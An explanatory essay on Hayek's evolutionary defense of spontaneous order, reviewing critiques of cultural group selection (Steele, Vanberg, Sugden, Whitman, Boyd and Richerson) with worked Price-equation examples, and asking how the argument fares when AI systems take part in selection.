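# Objections to Hayek's evolutionary defense of spontaneous order when AI drives selection

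## What is Hayek's evolutionary argument for trusting undesigned order?

Friedrich Hayek (1899–1992) was an economist and political philosopher who wrote extensively about spontaneous order, a pattern that arises when many people follow rules and pursue their own ends without anyone designing the whole. In his later books, he argued that these rules come from cultural evolution, in which customs, rules and techniques change as people copy and keep some and drop others. On his account, groups live by different customs, some groups outlast or outgrow others, and the customs of the successful groups spread. He concluded that people should be slow to discard inherited rules, even rules whose point nobody can explain.

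That inference from long survival to a reason for trust is the evolutionary defense of spontaneous order. Hayek applied it to human societies, whose customs mostly changed over generations. People now copy some AI systems and discard others, let AI choose among products and job applicants, and give it some of the work of running firms. In each case, AI is part of a selection process, and it is not obvious that the argument still applies.

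### Order without a designer

Language is the usual example of an order that nobody designed. Speakers copy one another because they want to be understood, and they occasionally change a word. The resulting grammar is so intricate that linguists have trouble writing it down, yet children produce correct sentences they have never heard before without being able to state the rules. Hayek (1982), in *Law, Legislation and Liberty*, first published in three volumes between 1973 and 1979, puts morals, law and money in the same class. He describes them all, in a phrase borrowed from the eighteenth-century Scottish philosopher Adam Ferguson, as "the result of human action but not of human design".

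Hayek defines "order" fairly minimally. A society is orderly if someone who knows part of it can form expectations about the rest that have a good chance of being correct. For example, a visitor who knows that people in a town keep appointments and pay their debts can plan a week there without meeting most of them.

Rules alone do not guarantee even this much. If everyone followed the rule of trying to kill anyone they met, behavior would be perfectly regular, but there would be no society. So we need an explanation of why people ended up with rules that make a common life possible. The legal philosopher Gerald Postema argues in *Nature as First Custom* that Hayek's idea of spontaneous order cannot provide this explanation by itself, and that an undesigned order need not benefit the people in it and can harm them. On Postema's reading, spontaneous order explains how rules produce a pattern,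 and cultural evolution explains how a group came to have those rules. Any reason to trust the pattern must therefore come from something other than its being undesigned, and Hayek looked for that reason in the history of the rules.

### How the argument developed

Hayek came to this history fairly late. The economist Bruce Caldwell (2000), in *The Emergence of Hayek's Ideas on Cultural Evolution*, starts with a 1945 lecture in which Hayek praised Ferguson, David Hume and Adam Smith as the "true" individualists. By 1960 Hayek was calling the same tradition "evolutionary". Caldwell hypothesizes that Hayek's work on psychology and biology in the 1950s prompted the change. Hayek wrote a book on how the brain classifies sensory input, ran a seminar at the University of Chicago that the geneticist Sewall Wright attended, and took part in the university's Darwin centennial in 1959.

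The argument appears in three books, beginning with Hayek's *The Constitution of Liberty* (1960), which counts habits, skills, tools and institutions as forms of knowledge. In the passages that Caldwell quotes, Hayek describes them as adaptations to past experience that developed as less suitable conduct disappeared. He adds that whether a group prospers or dies out depends as much on its ethical code as on how well it has learned to meet its material needs. He does not promise that social evolution leaves people more satisfied than before.

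Hayek proposed a mechanism in a 1967 essay, where he wrote that rules pass from one individual to another, but selection acts on how well the resulting order of the whole group works. The three volumes of *Law, Legislation and Liberty* then build a legal and political theory on this idea. The first volume states it most plainly, saying that people adopted practices for various reasons, or by accident, and that the practices that lasted did so because they enabled the group to prevail over others. In the epilogue to the third volume, Hayek treats culture as a source of human values separate from genes and deliberate reasoning. He also uses the term "group selection" there, and Caldwell believes this is the first time it appears in Hayek's work.

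In *The Fatal Conceit* (1988), Hayek condensed all this into a polemic against socialism. The book needs some care as evidence because Hayek's health was failing and his editor, the philosopher W. W. Bartley, helped him finish it. Caldwell thinks nobody will ever settle how much of the text is Bartley's. The argument below does not depend on the doubtful parts, since the volumes of 1973 to 1979 support every step.

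### The argument in numbered premises

Hayek never laid the argument out in this form. Put together from the three books, it runs:

1. Groups differ in the rules their members follow.
2. Groups with better rules prevail over other groups, and their rules spread with them.
3. Nobody need know why the rules work for this to happen.
4. The rules that survive therefore hold knowledge that no planner has.
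5. We should therefore be slow to replace them by design.

Premises 1 to 3 are claims about history, and premises 4 and 5 are what Hayek infers from them.

The differences in premise 1 come largely from people who break the rules. According to Hayek, bartering with outsiders, competing with fellow craftsmen and lending money at interest all began as offenses against custom. The offenders sought their own advantage and had no theory about how this would affect the community. Some of these practices turned out to help the groups that adopted them.

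Premise 2 carries most of the weight, and the word "better" in it is easy to misread. It means better at making the group prevail. It does not mean morally better, and Hayek himself denied that the survivors of cultural evolution are necessarily good. He names several routes by which a group can prevail:

- **Population growth.** The group raises more children than its neighbors do, or draws in outsiders who take on its rules.
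- **Conquest.** Groups that failed to acquire the traits needed for larger societies probably died at the hands of groups that had them.
- **Imitation.** A few people practice a rule and many others copy it.

Hayek's emphasis varies between texts. In the 1979 epilogue he suggests that attracting outsiders may have mattered more than faster breeding, while in the summary that opens *The Fatal Conceit* he refers to the comparative growth of population and wealth. Postema reads him as allowing for violence but expecting peaceful processes to be more typical.

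Cultural group selection is the spread of a culture's rules by any of these routes. Hayek appeals to groups because some rules are unwelcome to the people who follow them. His example is the merchant's morality, under which people withhold help from needy neighbors to serve thousands of strangers they will never meet. Hayek thinks this goes against human instinct, and that people following their feelings would have kept sharing. In his view, the rule lasted because the groups that practiced it prospered and grew.

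Premise 3 separates the argument from ordinary respect for experience. A doctor who sticks with a treatment because she has watched it work can give that reason, but someone who keeps a custom often has no such reason and may not be able to put the custom into words. Hayek observes that early rules often took the form of magic or ritual, and that anyone joining a group had to accept all its rules, though few members understood what depended on any particular one. A rule can still spread if the group that follows it does well.

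The "knowledge" in premise 4 is a rule's track record. Hayek writes that early rules of conduct probably contained more "intelligence" than people's thoughts about their surroundings did. This is a metaphor, and Postema gives it a modest reading. Strictly, a rule contains no stock of ancestral wisdom; it has only proved adequate across a wide range of circumstances. Those circumstances were limited to the environment of the time and whichever rival groups happened to be nearby, so a better rule may never have been tried. The rule holds knowledge that a planner starting from first principles lacks, in the sense that it has this track record.

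The conclusion in premise 5 is weaker than Hayek's polemical tone suggests. Hayek says people may question any single rule, but they have to judge it by how well it fits with the rest of the system and helps to maintain the overall order. They can "tinker" with tradition but cannot redesign it wholesale. He later restated this by saying that an understanding of cultural evolution gives established rules the benefit of the doubt and places the burden of proof on the reformer. Reformers can meet that burden, and the first volume of *Law, Legislation and Liberty* has a section on why grown law needs correction by legislation.

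### The separate argument from dispersed knowledge

Readers often conflate Hayek's evolutionary argument with his older argument for markets because both are about knowledge. *The Use of Knowledge in Society* (Hayek, 1945) is the classic statement of the older argument, which concerns current facts scattered among millions of people, such as which mine has flooded or which workshop has metal to spare.

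The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Friedrich Hayek* gives his example of tin becoming scarcer, either because someone has found a new use for it or because a source of supply has failed. The price rises, and users of tin economize without needing to know the cause. No central office could do this as well, because it would have to collect facts that people discover only on the spot. On the encyclopedia's account, a faster computer would not help, because some of the information does not exist until buyers and sellers deal with each other and find out what they will accept.

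The knowledge argument is about how an order uses present facts, while the evolutionary argument is about how people acquired the order's rules and whether that history is a reason to trust them. Either argument can be sound while the other fails. If a government designed a new market in fishing permits, the evolutionary argument would not support it, because the market would have no history of selection. Yet if the knowledge argument is right, the permit price would soon reflect facts about boats, fuel and fish that no ministry has on file. The knowledge argument doesn't apply to a custom of resting one day in seven, which involves no prices and conveys no information about people's current circumstances. A follower of Hayek could still defend it on the ground that groups with this custom have lasted.

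Hayek connected his knowledge argument to his evolutionary one. In the 1945 essay he already describes the price system as "just one of those formations which man has learned to use". In *The Fatal Conceit* he first claims that capitalism uses dispersed knowledge better than any alternative, then asks separately how people came to acquire such an order. His answer is cultural evolution. He also concedes there that evolutionary premises alone do not prove that evolved rules always help a population survive, and he uses economic analysis to fill the gap. So for market rules, the evolutionary argument depends on the knowledge argument much more than the reverse.

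The distinction matters because AI could threaten either argument without threatening the other. A machine that could gather every relevant fact about tin would weaken the knowledge argument, but it would not explain why some rule of inheritance had outlasted its rivals. AI that changed which groups prevail, and why, would threaten the evolutionary argument, even if the price of tin continued to coordinate how people use it.

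### Three things "AI drives selection" can mean

AI-driven selection is a loose phrase. It covers three situations, and they put pressure on different premises.

In one of them, selection acts on AI systems themselves. Developers copy some models and abandon others, and later systems descend from earlier ones. A family of such systems, or lineage, can spread or die out much as a custom can. This first affects premise 1. Hayek's variants were rules that groups of people lived by, so a rule that spread had at least been compatible with keeping some people alive. A lineage of AI systems is not a rule that any group has to live by. Premise 2 then needs restating before anyone can judge whether it is true, because it is no longer clear what prevails over what, or whether AI lineages have any counterpart to having more children and drawing in outsiders.

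AI can also do the selecting, as when a recommendation system determines which songs people hear, a screening program rejects job applicants, or a purchasing agent picks a supplier. This affects premise 2. In Hayek's account, nobody picks the winning rules, and the fortunes of whole groups determine which rules spread. Here, the outcome depends on a selection criterion inside the AI system, meaning whatever in fact determines which variants spread, whether or not anyone chose it. The criterion might be a score that an engineer wrote or a preference that emerged in training and that nobody has examined. Premise 3 can still be true, since variants can spread without anyone understanding why. But premise 4 is weaker, because the survivors' track record now shows only that they satisfy the selector.

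The remaining possibility is that AI runs the institutions that compete, such as firms, banks or government offices. This case is the easiest to miss because premises 1 to 3 could all remain true as written. Institutions would differ in their rules, some would prevail, and nobody would need to know why. The difficulty arises at premise 4. Hayek's groups prevailed through their members, who raised children, welcomed newcomers, fought, or lived in a way that others wanted to copy, so the rules that survived partly reflected what had sustained people. A firm that hardly needs people could outgrow its rivals under rules that don't reflect this, which would weaken the case for being slow to replace those rules (premise 5).

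The three can occur together, as when a firm run by AI uses an AI purchasing agent to choose between competing AI models. All three concern premise 2 or what follows from it. Critics disputed that premise long before anyone applied it to machines, because many of them doubt that selection between human groups ever worked as Hayek described.

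## Does selection between human groups work the way Hayek needs?

Selection between groups could spread useful rules without anyone understanding them, but only under fairly strict conditions. There must be many separate groups, each group's rules must stay much the same for long enough to affect whether the group succeeds, and successful groups must leave copies of themselves. In *Hayek's Theory of Cultural Group Selection*, David Ramsay Steele (1987) concluded that human societies hardly ever meet these conditions. He published in a libertarian journal and objected to Hayek's account of how institutions arose, not to Hayek's liberalism.

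### Groups, copies and generations

Selection can change one detail at a time when the members of a population are otherwise nearly alike. A rat that resists poison leaves more young than the similar rats around it, and its young inherit the resistance along with everything else. Steele could find no population of societies like this. Societies that trade heavily and help each other in war are effectively a single unit of selection. Societies with little contact differ in so many ways at once that selection can't separate the good details from the bad. His example is England. There was only one England, not thousands of which most died out, and its political order changed over centuries as its people improvised, fought each other and reacted to events abroad.

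Cultures also have no offspring in the usual sense. The closest example Steele could think of was ancient Greek cities founding colonies, but the colonies began to diverge from their mother cities at once, while still dealing with the rest of the Greek world. Selection between groups would also be too slow. Hayek stressed that culture changes much faster than genes, but whole groups die and multiply more slowly than their members, so if group selection drove cultural change, culture should change more slowly than genes. Customs that change within a lifetime must be changing for some other reason.

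Selection also depends on accurate copying, because an adaptation builds up only if whatever selection favors in one round is still there, largely unaltered, many rounds later. Steele uses this requirement to criticize Hayek's advice on reform. Hayek held that a rule's value depends on the whole set of rules around it, but he also let judges and legislators repair the set piece by piece. Each repair produces a new set with no track record. By Hayek's own reasoning, even the unchanged rules then lose their claim to respect, because they now belong to a system that selection has never tested.

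The evidence on copying has moved somewhat in Hayek's favor since then. *Cultural Phylogenetics of the Tupi Language Family in Lowland South America* (2012) used family trees of languages to estimate how often customs change. Among Tupi speakers, shamanism, beliefs about paternity, and warfare each changed about once in 10,000 years. The median of 48 estimates from the Austronesian, Bantu and Indo-European families was 2.9 changes per 10,000 years. So single customs can be very stable, but this does not show that whole systems of rules are, and Steele's objection was mainly about systems.

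The philosopher Kim Sterelny objects to the idea of copying for a different reason. According to *Major transitions in sociocultural evolution* (2025), he argues that people learn from many others and from their own experience, so a custom in one person has no clear parent and forms no clear lineage. This is compatible with the Tupi figures, because a village can keep a custom for millennia even if no villager learned it from any one person. If anything, this makes the village a better candidate than the villager for the unit that inherits customs, although Sterelny also has doubts about selection between groups.

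### Growth, conquest and imitation

In Hayek's account, rules spread through population growth, conquest or imitation. Steele points out that a group can succeed by one of these routes while failing by another. For much of history, city populations grew more slowly than the countryside around them, and many cities would have shrunk without newcomers from the farms. Rural customs were therefore more successful as measured by births, and urban customs as measured by where people chose to live. Conquerors also often lose their own customs. The grandchildren of the Scandinavians who took Normandy spoke only French, which Steele attributes mainly to conquerors having children with local women, who raised them.

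His sharpest criticism concerns imitation. To adopt a practice from group B, a member of group A has to learn something about B, decide that B is doing better, and form a theory about which of B's practices are responsible. He then has to judge that the benefits to him of adopting them outweigh the drawbacks, and copy enough of them correctly. This takes conscious judgment, which Hayek's theory was supposed to do without (premise 3). The judgment can also be wrong, as with the cargo cults of the Pacific that Steele mentions, whose members copied Western practices on a mistaken theory of why the West was successful. And since people nearly always copy selectively, they break up the package of rules that, according to Hayek, works only as a whole.

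Steele proposes instead that customs evolve as the bicycle did. People designed each change to the bicycle and riders kept the changes that worked, though nobody could have designed the modern version from scratch. Civilizations with worse bicycles didn't have to die out. He also cites the macaques on Koshima Island in Japan, where one monkey began washing sweet potatoes in the sea and most of the others took up the habit. Because no group of monkeys had to replace another, the habit spread many thousands of times faster than it could have through group selection.

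If Steele is right, a rule's age still counts somewhat in its favor, since many people over a long period found that it worked. But if people could judge rules competently then, they presumably still can, so the argument gives much less reason to defer to old rules.

In the bicycle story, a rider can feel at once whether a new gear is an improvement, and she gets the benefit herself. But some of the rules that interested Hayek disadvantage the person who follows them and mostly benefit others. A merchant who keeps an expensive promise to a stranger helps maintain a general trust that benefits everyone, including people who break their own promises. Individual trial and error explains why people keep rules that benefit them, but it does not easily explain rules like this one, for which a theory of group selection would be most useful.

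### Rules that cost the people who follow them

The economist Viktor Vanberg (1986) argued in *Spontaneous Market Order and Social Rules* that groups do not solve this problem either. A market, he observed, is always a set of rules restricting what its participants may do, so a defender of markets has to explain where such rules come from. The law professor Todd Zywicki (2000) quotes the core of Vanberg's objection in *Was Hayek Right About Group Selection After All?* Vanberg grants that people in a group with good rules do better than people in a group without them. But within the good group, those who carry the burden of the rules do worse than free riders, who enjoy the benefits without sharing the burden. If members copy whoever around them is doing best, they will copy the free riders, and the rule will break down inside the group while the group is still ahead of its neighbors.

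So two pressures work against each other, and the question is which is stronger. The geneticist George Price worked out in the early 1970s how to separate them. For groups, his equation is:

w̄ Δz̄ = Cov(w_g, z_g) + E(w_g Δz_g)

Here z_g is the share of group g that follows the rule, z̄ is the share in the whole population, and Δ means the change over one round of copying. Fitness, w_g, is the average number of copies a member of group g leaves, whether children or converts, and w̄ is its average over everyone. Larger groups count proportionally more in the averages.

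- **Cov(w_g, z_g)** is the between-group term. It is positive when groups with more rule-followers grow faster, and it gets larger as the groups become more different from one another.
- **E(w_g Δz_g)** is the within-group term, the average of the changes inside each group, weighted by how fast each group grows. It is negative when free riders do better than the followers who live beside them.

The equation is bookkeeping and holds for anything that comes in groups and leaves copies, including hens, firms and AI agents.

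In a simple model with two groups of 100 people, everyone has a base fitness of 1 and gains 0.5 times the share of rule-followers in their own group. Following the rule lowers a person's fitness by 0.1. In a group where 80% follow the rule, free riders have a fitness of 1.4 and followers 1.3. The 80 followers leave 104 copies and the 20 free riders leave 28, so the followers' share falls from 80% to 78.8%. In a group where 20% follow the rule, free riders have a fitness of 1.1 and followers 1.0, and the followers' share falls from 20% to 18.5%. Although their share falls in both groups, it rises overall from 50% to 51.7% (124 of 240 people), because the first group grows to 132 members and the second only to 108.

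The result depends on how different the groups are. In all three cases below, half the people follow the rule at the start and average fitness is 1.2, so the change in the share who follow it is the sum of the two terms divided by 1.2.

| Followers in each group at the start | Between-group term | Within-group term | Followers overall after one round |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% and 20% | +0.036 | −0.016 | 51.7% |
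| 55% and 45% | +0.001 | −0.025 | 48.0% |
| 50% and 50% (groups fully mixed) | 0 | −0.025 | 47.9% |

With shares of 55% and 45%, the more rule-abiding group still grows faster, but not by enough for followers to gain overall. Mixing the groups removes the advantage altogether. Population geneticists use F_ST for the fraction of all variation in the population that comes from differences between groups. Followers gain overall only if F_ST is greater than the cost divided by the benefit, which here is 0.1/0.5, or 20%. F_ST is 36% in the top row of the table and 1% in the middle row.

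Even in the favorable case, followers gain only temporarily. If the 80% and 20% groups remain sealed off from each other and nothing else changes, followers reach about 59% of the total after eight rounds. Their share of the total then declines toward zero, because their share within each group shrinks from the start. For the rule to last, followers must keep regrouping with other followers, or something must stop free riders from doing better than their neighbors.

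### What could stop free riders

Zywicki thinks selection between human groups often works the way Hayek needs. His essay reviews *Unto Others*, a book by the philosopher Elliott Sober and the biologist David Sloan Wilson that revived group selection in biology. He draws from it three conditions for group selection: the rule must benefit the group, it must be able to spread to new populations, and the group must limit free riding. He considers it an empirical question whether a particular case meets them.

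One of his examples is poultry breeding. Farmers who bred from the hens that laid the most eggs were partly selecting for aggression, since a hen can rank first by pecking her cagemates until they lay less. When breeders bred from the best cages instead, egg production rose by 160% in six generations and fewer hens died. Group selection can therefore be powerful under good conditions, but here the breeders kept the cages separate and chose among them, which nobody does for societies.

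Business firms are a closer comparison. A firm is a team whose members can shirk, and it pays a supervisor to catch them. Zywicki argues that in a society without a supervisor, social norms and people's willingness to punish those who break them do this job. He admits that punishment benefits the whole group, so members can free ride by leaving it to others. He answers that punishing may burden the punishers very little, as when a village stops dealing with a cheat, and that a group can delegate it to a church or a court.

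Suppose that in the two-group example, punishment makes free riders lose 0.1 while punishers lose almost nothing. Followers and free riders then do equally well within each group, so the within-group term drops to zero and even a small difference between groups is enough for the rule to spread. If 55% of one group and 45% of the other follow the rule, its overall share rises from 50% to 50.1% in a round, whereas without punishment it fell to 48.0%.

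Modern work on cultural group selection has taken roughly this direction, much of it by the anthropologist Robert Boyd and the environmental scientist Peter Richerson. *The Current Evidence for Hayek's Cultural Group Selection Theory* (2010) traces the revival to their 1985 book and considers Hayek largely vindicated. It argues that genetic group selection among humans would need some groups to die out and migrants to stay away, since newcomers bring their genes with them. Cultural selection needs neither, because immigrants and defeated peoples can adopt another group's customs. In Boyd and Richerson's models, a custom can spread because the groups that have it survive and grow, because other groups imitate them, or because people move to them.

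The models also need something to keep groups different from each other. Early versions relied on conformism, a tendency to copy what most people nearby do. Daniel Smith (2020), in *Cultural group selection and human cooperation*, reviewed the evidence for this and found it weak. In experiments with economic games, people tend to copy whoever earns the most, and the top earners are often the most selfish players. *Why humans might help strangers* (2015) points to mathematical models in which conformist copying undermines costly helping. More recently, *Norm reinforcement, not conformity or environmental factors* (2024) modeled several ways groups might keep their differences, and its title favors norm reinforcement, in which people hold each other to the local norm.

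If punishment keeps people following a rule, then following it is in each person's interest, and nobody is making a sacrifice. Groups settle into different arrangements, each stable because no one gains by deviating, and selection then operates among these arrangements. Smith quotes Boyd as saying that the theory concerns arrangements of this kind and does not predict that people will be altruists. This is a good answer to Vanberg, but punishment can stabilize practically any rule, including a useless one, so a custom may be firmly established in a group without helping it. Only competition with other groups could supply evidence that the custom helps the group, and whether helping the group means helping its members is a further question.

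### How much of human cooperation it explains

Nobody seriously disputes that cultures compete. Smith calls the evidence irrefutable in some cases, such as farmers displacing hunter-gatherers, the colonization of the Americas and the rise of nation states. Researchers disagree about how much of human cooperation this competition explains. The disagreement peaked in 2016, when researchers published commentaries on a long statement of the theory by Richerson and colleagues.

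Tooby and Cosmides (2016), two founders of evolutionary psychology, noted that the article began by calling cultural group selection "essential" to explaining human cooperation but ended by asking readers to take it seriously as one explanation. They agreed that it is possible. Barclay and Krupp (2016), in *The burden of proof for a cultural group selection account*, accepted it as a plausible force but found no demonstration that it came first in the chain of causes. Lamba (2016) made the case stated in the title *The empirical evidence that does not support cultural group selection models*. Smith cites Lamba's research among the grounds for doubting that people learn to cooperate by conforming.

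Fuentes and Kissel (2016) objected on more technical grounds that the proposal lacked a connection to the record of human evolution and misapplied F_ST. Supporters of the theory had used opinion surveys to estimate F_ST for neighboring groups, and got values consistently above 1% and in some cases above 60%. Cultural differences between neighbors came out about ten times as large as genetic ones. These estimates are encouraging for the theory, since in the two-group example an F_ST of 1% was far too low and 36% was enough.

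But surveys largely record what people say they value, while selection can act only on what they do. Smith cites the Mukogodo of Kenya, who say they prefer sons but invest more in their daughters. If mismatches like this are common, the survey figures overstate how much variation selection can act on.

Rules that serve the group can also be explained without group selection. *Self-Interest and the Design of Rules* (Singh, Wrangham and Glowacki 2017) proposes that rules reflect how much power each party has to enforce what it wants. Suppose each family in a village wants the others to keep their animals away from the well. Together they can punish any family that doesn't, so the village ends up with a rule that keeps its water clean. The rule is good for the village, but competition with other villages played no part in producing it. An observer who saw only the finished rule could easily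 mistake it for a product of group selection. This is a problem for Hayek, because he too inferred group selection largely from its supposed results.

### The version that survives, and its speed

The best-known attempt to measure selection between human groups directly is *Can Group-Functional Behaviors Evolve by Cultural Group Selection?* (Soltis, Boyd and Richerson, 1995). It uses anthropologists' records from New Guinea, where small stateless groups often fought wars. If Hayek's mechanism worked anywhere through groups dying out, it should have worked there.

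Peter Turchin, who models the rise of large states, summarizes the data from Soltis and colleagues in his blog post *The New Guinea Puzzle*. Among the Mae Enga, 18% of clans went extinct in each 25-year generation. Rates for other peoples on the island ranged from 1.6% to 31.3%, with a median of 16.7%. *Cultural extinction in evolutionary perspective* (2021) gives a single figure of 10% from the same study. Few of these extinctions were massacres. Typically, a clan lost a war to a neighbor, and most of its members scattered to other clans where they had relatives. From such rates, Soltis and colleagues estimated that a trait that benefits the group would take 500 to 1,000 years to spread to most groups.

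A rough calculation gives similar numbers. Suppose 10% of clans have a helpful rule, only clans without it die out, and the survivors of both kinds fill the gaps in proportion to their numbers. If a sixth of the clans without the rule disappear each generation, the rule reaches 90% of clans in about 600 years. If 10% disappear each generation, it takes a little over 1,000 years, and if 1.6% do, it takes nearly 7,000. These assumptions are generous, since real clans also die out through bad luck or bad harvests, whatever their rules.

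All this concerns a single trait, and Turchin gives a reason to think that entire cultures replace each other far more slowly. The New Guinea clans that destroyed one another mostly belonged to the same people and spoke the same language. More than 1,000 languages survive on the island, so one culture can rarely have wiped out another. In terms of Price's equation, the fighting was fierce but the groups were too alike for it to select much. Turchin attributes this to the mountains and forests, which kept wars small. He contrasts New Guinea with the Eurasian steppe, where a few peoples repeatedly spread their languages over thousands of kilometers.

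A similar difficulty arises when groups compete mainly with their neighbors. Cooperative groups tend to have cooperative neighbors, which are hard to beat. *The evolution of morality and the role of commitment* (2021) describes this as a cancellation effect that makes costly cooperation harder to evolve, though not impossible.

Boyd's version of Hayek's mechanism therefore holds up best. In it, groups settle into different arrangements that are stable from within, and some arrangements spread at the expense of others. This avoids Vanberg's free-rider problem, and it answers one of Steele's main objections because it does not require cultures to reproduce as wholes. When the mechanism works through the death of groups, it takes roughly 500 to 1,000 years per rule under favorable conditions. That is fast enough to have shaped societies over the 10,000 years since farming began, but much too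 slow to explain a commercial or legal practice that spread in a few generations.

Imitation and migration can be faster, but their speed depends partly on what outsiders can see. *Evidence of cultural group selection in territorial lobstering in Maine* illustrates this with two innovations that a group of lobster fishers might make. If the group puts radio antennas on its boats, neighboring groups can see them and copy them. A good bookkeeping system is invisible from outside, so it may spread only as the groups that lack it fail. The bookkeeping case is the one that fits Hayek's theory, because outsiders don't have to understand the practice for it to spread, but it is also the slower one. The antennas spread quickly because people see them and expect them to be useful, as with Steele's bicycle.

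Migration comes closer to what Hayek wanted, because it can be fairly quick and requires little understanding of the rules. A family that moves to a prosperous town for the wages has to live by the town's rules, even if it doesn't know which of them made the town prosperous. Migration selects for whatever people look for in a place to live, but only while they are free to leave and the town's residents still want newcomers.

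## Does the survival of a rule show that it is good for people?

Even if selection between human groups works as well as Hayek hoped, the survival of today's rules shows only that they had high fitness, meaning that people copied or kept them at a higher rate than the alternatives. Whether the rules also make people's lives better is a separate question, which some sympathetic readers raised soon after *The Fatal Conceit* came out.

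### Rules that spread without helping

The economist Robert Sugden (1989) wrote *The Evolution of the Market* for *The Fatal Conceit by F. A. Hayek*, a symposium on Hayek's book (Palmer, Kukathas and colleagues, 1989). He agreed with Hayek that nobody designed the market and that nobody could have. But an anthill is also a remarkable unplanned order, he argued, and this doesn't make it good. Evolution selects whatever gets copied, and Sugden sees no adequate reason in that for leaving the result alone.

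Hayek expected market rules to win because specialization feeds more people and so helps a group to grow. Sugden objects that a larger population does not guarantee success in war. A market economy may not help much either, because armies run on command, and a country with a badly run planned economy can still have an efficient army.

A growing group can also crowd out its neighbors peacefully. If farmers enclose more land as their numbers rise, nearby hunters have less game and may die out. But one group's growth can also help a slower-growing neighbor to grow. If the neighbor hires migrant workers from the faster-growing group, its labor becomes cheaper, which helps it grow too.

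Sugden then suggests that it may be a mistake to think about the survival of groups at all, since the theory needs to explain the survival of rules. A rule can last if each person finds it worth following when most others do. It can spread from a small start if people also find it worth following when few others do. Neither condition requires the rule to support many people or help them live well. Sugden points out that deadly viruses are also successful at copying themselves in human populations.

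His example is a community that farms and fishes for its own needs until a few members begin trading with outsiders. The traders do better than their neighbors, the neighbors imitate them, and self-sufficiency breaks down. The extra fishing may then wipe out the fish. This can happen even though everyone acts sensibly. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 100 families each start with 10 units of income. A family that sells fish gains 3 units, but by thinning the stock it reduces every family's income, including its own, by 0.05 units. The first family to trade ends up with 12.95 units, while the others have 9.95. Each remaining family also gains by switching, whatever the others do. When all 100 have switched, each has 8 units, down from 10.

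In Vanberg's objection, free riders could destroy a rule that helped the group. Here a rule that harms the group takes over completely, even without competition from another group. Sugden thinks markets probably do promote population growth, and each trade benefits the people who make it. But he argues that nobody can infer that markets are beneficial overall from the fact that they spread.

Some of Hayek's defenders accept part of this. Perote-Peña (2025), in *F. A. Hayek's Thinking in the Light of Evolutionary Science*, argues that recent research largely vindicates Hayek, but also that Hayek always measured success by the reproduction of groups. Hayek apparently overlooked the possibility that customs spread according to how quickly people copy them, an idea the French sociologist Gabriel Tarde had already proposed. Perote-Peña adds that a norm may help everyone in a group survive and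 reproduce, or only some members, such as an elite, or nobody.

### Growth in population and wealth

Sugden's objection doesn't cover the cases in which groups do win by growing. Hayek measures success by growth in population and wealth, which is closer to human welfare than mere copying is, because people who starve don't multiply. But population and wealth can grow while people's lives get worse.

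Hayek came close to addressing this problem when he discussed average income. He accepted that the average may fall as a population grows, but argued that this need not mean anyone has become poorer, because the newcomers may be poor people who would otherwise never have been born or would have died young. The arithmetic is right, as the middle column of this invented example shows. In the last column, the population grows by the same amount, but everyone who was there at the start loses a tenth of their income.

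| | Before | Growth with gains | Growth with losses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Population | 100 | 200 | 200 |
| Income of each of the 20 original rich | 100 | 110 | 90 |
| Income of each of the 80 original poor | 20 | 22 | 18 |
| Income of each of the 100 newcomers | – | 15 | 15 |
| Total income | 3,600 | 5,460 | 4,740 |
| Average income | 36 | 27.3 | 23.7 |

Population doubles and total income rises in both cases, so both are successes by Hayek's measure, and either group might outgrow its neighbors. Someone could prefer the last column to the first because 100 more people are alive, but that is a moral view about the value of additional lives, and selection can't show whether it is right.

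Hayek did not claim to have settled whether a rule's survival shows that it is good for people. He wrote that we can hardly call growth in the human population good in any absolute sense, and that he was only explaining which practices had prevailed. He also saw no reason to think that selection had much to do with happiness. If anything, he expected people who aimed simply at happiness to lose out to people who just wanted to stay alive.

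Hayek suggests that the practices that helped groups multiply may have included killing infants, abandoning the old and sick, and killing people the group considered dangerous. On his account, evolution tends to maximize the number of future lives, not the number of people alive now. A fertile mother may therefore matter more to a group's success than most of its babies or old people.

Steele adds that any such success occurred in the past. A culture that grew rapidly must have allowed rapid growth, and probably encouraged it, under the conditions of the time, and one that conquered others must have been good at conquest, or at least not very bad at it. He warns against assuming that whatever favors one thing we like about civilization favors the rest.

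Hayek's discussion of family size illustrates Steele's point about past conditions. Hayek says that poor people outside the market economy responded to a little extra wealth by having enough children to support them in old age. Many kept the custom after moving to the edges of fast-growing cities, where circumstances were different. He expected it to fade as they adopted city habits. Until then, the custom's long history was a poor guide to whether it still suited them.

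### The charge that Hayek approved of whatever survives

Many critics have accused Hayek of thinking like Dr. Pangloss, who insists in Voltaire's *Candide* that everything is for the best. The political philosopher John Gray complained that Hayek often treated the mere persistence of a tradition as a sign that it was useful. The sociologist Björn Hallerod went further, arguing that by Hayek's logic every existing society is good, which would include Nazi Germany.

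Hayek denied that a rule's survival shows it is good for people. He said he did not intend to commit the naturalistic fallacy, the mistake of inferring that something is good because it exists or is natural. He noted that cockroaches have also survived for a very long time, and he did not think this gave them moral value. He did claim that modern civilization could not continue without certain traditions, such as private property, and that discarding them would condemn a large part of mankind to poverty and death.

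This is a serious argument, but it rests on economics, like much of Hayek's case for market rules. It would apply just as well to a market someone designed last year.

Whitman's (1998) *Hayek contra Pangloss on Evolutionary Systems*, in *Constitutional Political Economy*, is the fullest defense of Hayek against the charge. Whitman finds that evolution would produce the best possible result only if two assumptions were true, and that both are false.

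One condition is unlimited time, in which every possible variant would eventually appear and compete with its rivals. At any actual date, many good variants have not yet appeared and many bad ones have not yet died out. Whitman gives the example of a gannet that lays one egg at a time although it could raise two chicks. A closely related gannet in similar conditions does lay two.

The other assumption is that the environment is stable and that the evolving things do not change it. If the environment shifts, adaptation lags behind it. If each new trait alters the environment, there may be no best trait to arrive at, and the current winner may be only the latest one. For example, trait B might replace A, and C replace B, after which A does better than C and the cycle starts again.

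A rule can also survive because past decisions make it hard to change. Hayek compared case law to a one-way street because judges who have gone some distance in one direction often can't turn back, even when the results are clearly undesirable. He thought this sometimes made legislation necessary. Whitman therefore sees no contradiction between Hayek's respect for tradition and his desire to reform parts of it.

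Whitman's defense succeeds against critics who say that Hayek thought every surviving rule was the best possible, but it also somewhat weakens Hayek's position. Whitman argues that evolution would not perfect a trait even by the standard on which traits are selected. He thinks it still less likely to satisfy an independent standard, except perhaps by coincidence. Human welfare is an independent standard unless something connects it to selection, so Hayek's followers still need to explain the connection.

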